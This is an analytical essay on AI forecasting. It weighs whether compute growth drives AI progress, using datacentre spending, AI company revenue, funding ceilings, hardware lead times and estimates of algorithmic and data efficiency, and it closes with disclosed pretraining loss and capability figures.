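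One commenter on Byrnes's essay uses evolution to argue for gradual progress. Each small step in evolution has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may consist of about 20 separate innovations. Researchers who found half of them would have a weaker but working AI, with a lot of work left. Another commenter replies that people copying the brain needn't find the parts in the order evolution did. Someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes adds that half a brain-like algorithm would attract little attention anyway, because language models could already do whatever it did.

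The argument about how quickly people learn is more open to objection. People often say that a teenager learns to drive in thirty hours, while self-driving cars need vastly more practice. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) replies that the teenager has already had about two decades of training from general experience of the world. Byrnes accepts that the comparison is unfair, and says his point was that AGI doesn't exist yet. The objection doesn't affect the estimate of 10^24 FLOP, which already includes those two decades.

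### Searching for an algorithm nobody has found

No publicly known algorithm does what Byrnes describes. He acknowledges that neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories of the cortex, that simulations based on them have no practical use, and that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't solved the problem. One commenter suspects there may be no great secret left to find. The commenter notes that several rival designs now perform about as well as the transformer but not much better, and takes this as a sign that most gains come from scale.

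Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. On the "hard" reading, scale is all AI needs. On the "soft" reading, methods that rely on computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Byrnes's algorithm would contradict only the hard reading, because it would learn for itself rather than rely on human knowledge.

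In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, to show that an important idea can stay hidden for a long time. A $1 million prize hadn't produced a proof, he wrote, but the proof might still turn out to be elegant. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

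A short proof may still exist, just as a simple algorithm for intelligence may. But in this case, an AI built with the current compute-intensive approach found a very long proof first. AGI could likewise be built with that approach before anyone discovers the efficient algorithm.

### Whether language models will fall short

The proof also bears directly on Byrnes's premise that language models will never become AGI. It was the most famous of many such results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) says, for example, that OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had solved or advanced several problems that had been open for decades.

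Byrnes had answered earlier results of this kind in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) and the discussion below it. In his view, language models absorb mathematics that people built over centuries and then make relatively small additions to it, whereas AlphaZero built its own knowledge of Go from nothing. He expects them to do best where they have human examples to learn from and answers a computer can check, and mathematics has plenty of both. He still believes people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever", though he finds it hard to turn this into specific predictions.

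The Riemann proof fits part of this answer. Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). But Byrnes also wrote that mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand such results using ideas they already have, and nobody can yet do that with this proof. A better test of his premise would be one he proposed, whether an AI can found a company and build it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help.

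His prediction about AI research looks less accurate. In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools like programming software and Google, and never to work like independent researchers. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 its models were leading about a quarter of its model development, under human supervision. This makes language models more likely to help find any more efficient algorithm that exists. If they do, much of the compute used for them will have contributed to the discovery, even if the resulting AGI needs only a few chips.

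## How far private money has gone without an economic boom

The leading AI companies will need more chips every year until somebody finds a much more efficient algorithm. Until then, proposition (a) depends on whether investors can keep paying for those chips while the economy grows at an ordinary rate. They have so far, and the build-out is now larger than the telecoms boom of the 1990s.

### What the technology companies spend

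A handful of US companies pay for most AI datacentres. Wachter and Wachter add up the capital spending of five of them (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) and compare it with US GDP.

| Year | Capital spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
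| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The totals include warehouses, offices and foreign datacentres, so they overstate AI's share of the US economy. But they leave out xAI and four smaller firms that rent out computing power, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

Spending in 2026 has run ahead of Wachter and Wachter's forecast. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that the four largest companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, compared with the forecast of $690 billion for the same four. The companies expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their total is likely to reach $1 trillion.

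In 2026, AI spending passed the telecoms boom's peak of about 1.5% of US GDP. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was bigger, at around 7% of national income by common estimates. The five companies' spending in 2026 is about 0.7% of world output.

Single training sites cost far less than these totals. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) puts the cost of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at $22 billion to $28 billion. Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas should cost a combined $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Cotra's ceiling for one training run was 1% of US GDP, or about $300 billion. Developers are still far below that ceiling, especially since a run occupies a site for only a few months.

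Free cash flow, the money a company has left after running costs and capital spending, has fallen at the companies backing AI. For Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together, it dropped from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its results, erasing $500 billion of market value. Slow growth in search advertising also worried Alphabet's investors, and Microsoft's shares rose despite its heavy spending, so the market wasn't simply rejecting AI investment. But the companies can no longer pay for much faster growth out of their other businesses. They will have to borrow or sell shares, which makes them more dependent on what outsiders expect from AI.

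### Revenue and Erdil's extrapolation

AI companies' sales have grown even faster than this spending. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, twelve times its 2024 revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). By 31 October, revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

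OpenAI's annualized revenue in early October was $50 billion, or $70 billion by Anthropic's accounting method. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains the difference. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

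By Anthropic's method, the two companies together sell about $150 billion a year, or 0.14% of world output. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that their combined sales rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5 times by August 2026. In 2023 Erdil thought the leading AI companies might need ten years to reach sales of $30 billion to $100 billion, but they needed about three. OpenAI's sales are still only a tenth of the $500 billion that Besiroglu said would change his mind.

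Nvidia's accounts test Erdil's forecast more directly, because he based it on them. According to Nvidia, revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up from $57 billion a year earlier. Annualized revenue therefore rose from $228 billion to $463 billion, or about $59 billion per quarter. In early 2025, Erdil had seen it rise by about $20 billion per quarter. At the new pace, straight-line growth would reach his end point of $20 trillion in 83 years instead of 250, so a straight-line projection from the earlier pace was a poor guide even over 18 months.

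Constant percentage growth has fitted better. Nvidia's revenue has to double 5.4 more times to reach $20 trillion, which would happen in early 2032 at one doubling a year. Erdil expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by 30% at each doubling. If that slowdown starts now, revenue would reach $20 trillion in about 20 years, or in less than eight if the growth rate falls by only 10% at each doubling.

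The past year neither refutes Erdil's forecast nor shows the slowdown it predicts. Nvidia's revenue grew 20% in the latest quarter, equivalent to 2.1-fold a year, which is about the same as its growth over the whole year. Nvidia forecasts about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would be a rise of 12%, or 1.6-fold a year. By Erdil's rule, revenue should not double again until about spring 2028, so another doubling by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence against his forecast.

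### Growth from building datacentres and growth from using AI

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The rate was 2.2% in the previous quarter and 0.2% at the end of 2025. All three rates are far below 30% a year.

Even the 4.3% is weak evidence of what AI can do, because building datacentres raises GDP whether or not anyone finds the AI useful. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a datacentre, including $60 million on imported servers. Imports don't count as domestic production, so GDP rises by $40 million. If the company spends the same amount the next year, GDP stays at its new level, so construction adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. AI that makes workers more productive, however, keeps output higher for as long as people use it, and the extra income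 can pay for more chips.

The rise in the five companies' spending between 2025 and 2026 equals about 1.2% of US GDP. This is a rough upper limit on its direct contribution to growth, and the true figure is lower because some of the spending goes to imports. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in the year to the end of 2025, or a little over 0.4 percentage points.

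The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in the third quarter of 2026. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, while imports of AI goods such as chips held growth back. *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply up to 4.3%* (Niu, 2026, in Chinese) puts the total drag from trade at 3.21 percentage points, though not all of it came from AI equipment. Consumer spending, which rose at a rate of 4.2%, also contributed to the strong quarter.

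AI construction may also displace other investment. Housing investment fell 3.3%, and Rainey says datacentres squeezed out home building. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, instead blames high mortgage rates and notes that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. If Rainey is right, the economy gained less from datacentres than their cost suggests.

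Gains from using AI should appear in productivity, but so far they are hard to find. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, near the low end of its range of annual growth over the past two years. Businesses may need years to reorganise around AI, and some of its benefits, such as better free services, don't enter GDP. AI companies' sales are also still small. OpenAI and Anthropic have added about $120 billion to their yearly sales rate in 2026, or 0.1% of world output.

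AI companies have therefore bought several years of rapidly growing compute without the economic growth that proposition (a) requires. People who believe (a) can still reply that the expensive part is yet to come.

### Nesov's funding ceiling

Nesov's 2025 essay makes this reply using estimates of the computing power and cost of the largest systems developers use for training, and of the size of the training run each system makes possible.

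| Year | FLOP per second | Cost | Possible training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 × 10^18 | – | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2024 | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2028 | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |

From 2022 to 2026, computing power grows about 3.55-fold a year. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.4, and higher spending has to account for the rest. The cost of a training system therefore rises about 2.35-fold a year, to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion just about plausible, but he thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

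Compute rises about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If funding then stops growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold rise would take 22 years, until about 2050. That rise would also achieve less if, as Nesov expects, developers run out of new natural text to train on at around the time funding stops growing.

One reader replied that Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of datacentres by 30% to 60%. Nesov answered that the saving would come only once. A 60% saving equals 2.8 years of progress at 1.4-fold a year, so the wait would fall from 22.5 years to just under 20. Margins haven't started to fall. In the latest quarter Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after production costs, slightly more than a year earlier.

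Another reader estimated compute growth from chip production. The compute in a training run depends on how powerful each square millimetre of chip is, how many square millimetres the world makes, and what share goes into the run. The reader expected these to grow 1.35-fold, 1.65-fold and 1.5-fold a year in the near term, or about 3.3-fold combined, which is close to Nesov's figure. In the longer term, the reader expected the share to stop rising while factories kept expanding. If chips improve 1.2-fold a year and production grows 1.3-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold a year, and a 2,000-fold rise takes 17 years. The reader admitted that the production figure might be too optimistic after 2035. Nesov doubted that more factories would help much when cost limits the size of a training system, because wafers are also getting harder to make.

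In 2026 Nesov revised his forecast for the largest runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. The figures for 2026 and 2028 are less than half his original ones. But he still expected compute to grow 2.2-fold a year between 2028 and 2031, a much milder slowdown than a drop to 1.4-fold. Even the lower figures may be too high, since Anthropic has disclosed that outside estimates of its training compute were usually too high.

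How far private investment can go without an economic boom depends on revenue. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that investors want a 15% return, so a $140 billion system has to earn about $56 billion a year, and a $770 billion system about $308 billion. These figures slightly overstate depreciation, because buildings last longer than chips, but they leave out electricity and staff. Anthropic already sells more than $56 billion a year, although it has many other costs to cover.

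Paying for the larger system would take much more sales growth. If the two companies' combined sales doubled every year from $150 billion, they would reach $1.2 trillion in late 2029. A $308 billion bill would then be about a quarter of their sales. Yet even if all those sales were new output, they would add only about 0.3 percentage points a year to world growth.

Sales of $1.2 trillion would probably be a transformative commercial success, but they wouldn't amount to an economic boom. So Nesov's argument supports the claim that AI must earn a great deal of money before anyone builds systems of this size, which is weaker than (a). Whether AI will earn that much depends on how long revenue can keep doubling, which Erdil and his critics dispute.

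### Lead times, power and chip factories

Even when money is available, developers face other limits, such as the wait between planning an investment and using the result. Epoch AI estimates the length of this wait in an essay on lead times.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
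| A new datacentre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large datacentre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The essay assumes that investors won't risk a thousandfold increase in compute in one step. They pay for perhaps ten times as much, wait for the new model to earn money, and then decide whether to continue. Each tenfold step adds about a year to the wait. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. That trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but Epoch AI's best guess was around 2035, which included longer lead times.

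Power is part of the problem. xAI's first Colossus datacentre needed around 300 megawatts, and one ten times as large would need a few big power stations. The largest US power stations have taken two to six years to build. Chip factories take even longer, and they depend on machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, that take 12 to 18 months to arrive. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced one to two million H100 chips in 2024, while a $300 billion investment could require tens or hundreds of millions of chips.

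Companies have since partly avoided the wait by ordering before they see the returns. According to Fitzgerald, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this total by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year for a company with yearly sales of $81 billion. The Epoch AI essay describes investors as more cautious than this.

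But ordering early doesn't always bring the equipment sooner. In October Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum reports.

xAI built Colossus in 122 days, so a determined company can sometimes be much faster than the table suggests. Epoch AI also accepts that the effect of lead times could be smaller than its best guess. The estimate applies to a developer's whole stock of compute, and training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of it.

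These delays don't support proposition (a) much, because a richer economy would have to order from the same chip factories and wait for the same power stations, at least until robots or better designs sped up construction. Like the adjustment costs in GATE, the delays are a bigger problem for (b).

### How a compute slowdown would delay AI agents

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser expected algorithmic improvements to become the main source of AI progress when compute growth slowed. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that algorithmic progress would slow too. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time.

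Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency in turn depends on experiment compute, and improvements get harder to find as they accumulate. After a short adjustment, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute stay in proportion, both parts slow down together:

future growth of time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizon / past growth of compute)

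Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so twofold growth a year is half as fast as fourfold growth. If compute grows fourfold a year while the time horizon doubles every seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025, then slowing compute growth to twofold a year would lengthen the doubling time to 14 months. Nesov's original slowdown, from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about 26 months.

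Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same methods but different amounts of compute. Under the model, time horizon plotted against training compute should give a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. A common slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off somewhat in the largest models.

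The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that can complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

The result depends on the assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their forecast would stop applying if one began. Later data also give reason for doubt. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, much faster than every seven months, and METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. Total research compute may have grown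 faster than training compute, in which case the assumption could still hold. Otherwise, something besides compute has been speeding up progress, and it could offset part of a slowdown.

### What investors seem to expect

Investors may keep compute growing if they believe AI will eventually repay them. Wachter and Wachter arrived at their estimate of a 2.7-fold productivity boom by working out what would have to happen for current spending to pay off.

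In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to its productivity. If AI equipment becomes 2.7 times as productive, companies want 2.7 times as much of it. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If that only replaced a quarter of their equipment as it wore out, they owned $620 billion worth. Let m be the factor by which they want to increase this stock. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, they replace old equipment once at the original level, buy the extra equipment, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock three times:

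155 + 620 × (m − 1) + 3 × 155 × m = 2,452

The right-hand side is their total spending over the four years in billions of dollars, which gives an m of about 2.7. The total includes an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. If spending stayed at $755 billion that year, m would fall to about 2.4.

A boom of this size wouldn't transform the whole economy, because the AI sector started at only about 3% of output. Wachter and Wachter calculate that it would add about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030, or a little over one point a year. Companies can therefore justify their current plans while expecting growth far below 30%.

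Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. If both happen, a one-in-four chance, GDP would be 58% higher by 2030 than it would otherwise have been. That is about 12% a year over four years, although most of it would come at the end. The 50% represents maximum uncertainty and isn't derived from the investment data.

The calculation shows what managers would have to believe, but they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point to the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers turned out to need. Companies may also be competing for a market that only one or two can win. If so, each builds as if it will win, and together they build too much. Calculated separately for each company, the boom is 2-fold at Amazon and 6.1-fold at Oracle, so the companies are betting on booms of different sizes.

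For proposition (a), however, money invested out of mistaken optimism still counts as private funding. A developer can train a model just as well on chips bought in a bubble, and investors have already paid for them. A crash would matter more for the next generation of training systems, which will cost several times as much as today's. If the crash came before 2028, the slowdown Nesov describes would start early and from a lower level of compute.

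## How much of AI progress comes from compute

A compute slowdown would slow AI progress only to the extent that compute has driven it. Proposition (b) is that compute is the main cause of progress. Testing this requires separating the gains from larger training runs from the gains from better methods and data, which is difficult because developers usually improve all three at once and publish little about any of them.

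### Two ways to measure algorithmic progress

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a capability level and track how much training compute it takes to reach it. If one developer reached a test score with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and another reached the same score with 10^24 FLOP in 2024, measured efficiency rose tenfold in a year. This method needs few assumptions, but the result often depends on a handful of models, and one wasteful training run can distort it. If good methods could already have reached the score with 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, the real improvement was about threefold.

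The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 and found gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that the result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe the developers of both models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next models to match them looked unusually efficient. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found that the method occasionally gives figures as high as 30,000-fold a year.

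The other approach fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. A simple version is

capability = p × log10(training compute) + q × years + constant

Here p is the number of points gained from ten times as much compute, and q is the number gained each year from better methods and data. A year of algorithmic progress therefore adds as many points as multiplying training compute by 10^(q/p).

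The share of progress attributed to compute is sensitive to p, the number of points scores gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Suppose, hypothetically, that scores rise 12 points a year while compute grows fourfold. If p is 8, compute accounts for 4.8 of the 12 points, and efficiency grows about eightfold a year. If p is 12, compute accounts for 7.2 points, and efficiency grows only 2.5-fold.

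Models of this kind often assume that every developer has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill of MIT pointed out that this is false and could bias the estimates in either direction. If the companies with the best methods also use the most compute, the model attributes some of the methods' benefit to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If companies with poor methods compensate with more compute, the model overestimates algorithmic progress. Ho, who made this assumption in an earlier paper, calls the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", because the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate. Taken as a continuous growth rate, that would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13%.

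Both methods also rely on outsiders' guesses about training compute. Neither fully covers post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text. Developers can also prepare models for the benchmarks used to measure capability.

### How fast efficiency has grown

In the best-known historical estimate, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly three times more efficient each year. Training compute rose by about seven orders of magnitude over a similar period, so larger training runs accounted for a little over 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

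Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI combined this scale with estimates of training compute and found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

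Our World in Data reports that the training compute of notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The table combines that rate with different estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from larger runs | Share from algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8.6× | 68% | 32% |
| 3× | 13× | 57% | 43% |
| 6× | 26× | 45% | 55% |
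| 10× | 43× | 39% | 61% |
| 50× | 215× | 27% | 73% |

Ho's best guess is that larger training runs account for well under half of progress, which counts against (b). But the plausible range is wide enough that either compute or software could be the larger contributor. From one of the cleaner comparisons, Ho calculates an efficiency gain of two to five times a year, which is near the bottom of that range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although training it took about the same compute.

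### Improvements that need large training runs

Ho also noted that a tenfold yearly gain would have raised efficiency about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Yet their designs don't look that different.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by undoing improvements to a small modern transformer one at a time, a procedure known as ablation, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements had raised training efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but because the gains overlapped, all of them together gave 7.9-fold. At this small scale, the combined gain was far below 22,000-fold.

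Gundlach and colleagues got a different result when they trained networks of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. But as compute rose, an early-style transformer and a modern one improved at nearly the same rate, so the changes made since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

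They identified one other improvement that depends on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the old advice wastes almost no compute in small runs, but the waste grows with the compute budget. People call the corrected recipe "Chinchilla scaling", after the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained with it.

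Gundlach and colleagues then reconstructed the total gain over the LSTM at the compute budgets of 2023.

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two scale-dependent innovations therefore supply 88% of the reconstructed gain, so measured "algorithmic progress" depends partly on growth in compute. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one in today's largest training run, and its advantage doubles whenever compute rises tenfold. A company adopts it, increases its compute tenfold every year and invents nothing else. The company's efficiency relative to the old method rises from 2 to 4 to 8, while its efficiency relative to the new method stays the same. If the company had kept its compute constant,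 its advantage would have stayed at 2.

Some of the growth listed as algorithmic progress in the table of growth rates would therefore disappear if training runs stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much, using totals from an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues. In that version, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold in runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, about half the gain depended on larger runs. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so developers who already had transformers would have gained very little more at that scale.

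These totals are much less certain than the experiments behind them. Ho points out that the experimental runs used at most about 10^18 FLOP, while the reconstruction extends to around 10^23. A small error in a curve's slope produces a large error in the result when extended over five orders of magnitude, and the slope may also change over that range. The reconstructed total is also a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain. Gundlach and colleagues left out gains from better ways of splitting text into pieces (perhaps 1.68-fold) and from better data (perhaps up to threefold) because they considered both figures highly uncertain.

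They may even have understated the role of scale. They counted mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of a model works on each piece of text, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, so developers with larger budgets benefit more. The gain reaches sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

Scale dependence explains less of the most recent progress. Ho observes that AI improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Methods that become more valuable only in larger training runs can't explain this improvement, but better data could.

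### How much comes from better data

Some algorithmic progress comes from better data rather than better methods. Developers once trained models on barely sorted web pages, but they now filter those pages heavily and add text that other models generate for training. Better data can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with about 3% of the training compute.

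Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared improvements in model recipes with improvements in data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a language model and a public collection of text. They trained models on many combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

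Over the six years, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The improvements were mostly independent, so a new model design helped about as much with old data as with new. The two gains multiply to 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

The 3.7-fold gain fits the ablations fairly well. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and in both experiments later changes to the transformer achieved little in small runs. But 1.9-fold a year is far below Epoch AI's sixfold. Patel and Han used only public recipes and data, left out post-training, and trained models far too small to gain much from scale-dependent methods. Any of these could explain part of the difference.

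The result for data may not carry over to large models either. A small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its training text carefully, while a large model can still learn from the useful parts of lower-quality text. Patel and Han note that strict filtering can even harm a large model, because the developer runs out of text and has to repeat the same material many times.

They also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure of what model research achieved. Very large training runs tend to fail in ways that small ones don't. Training becomes unstable, memory runs out, or moving data between chips takes too long. Much model research went into removing these obstacles. A change that makes a run of 10^26 FLOP possible may save no compute in a run of 10^19 FLOP, but without it the developer couldn't use the extra chips.

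Improving training data takes compute, because a developer needs chips to generate artificial text and to train test models that show whether a new mixture of data is better. The developer also has to pay people. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 or 2025, according to Ho. Better data can therefore reduce the size of the final training run while increasing the developer's total spending.

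### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about their models

Until late 2026, outsiders relied mostly on small experiments and guesses about the largest models. Then the two leading companies published figures for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's figures on 22 November, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's on 4 December.

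Both measure pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens (pieces of text). A loss of 0.99, roughly GPT-3.5's, corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to 47%.

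OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The loss curve doesn't show whether compute or algorithms caused the improvement. Raschka would like OpenAI to plot the same results against training FLOP, which would make it possible to distinguish their effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes three reasons to doubt the measurement: OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz considers this last explanation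 possible but unlikely.

Anthropic's disclosure is more useful here because it reports loss alongside capability. The capability figures in the table come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
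| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

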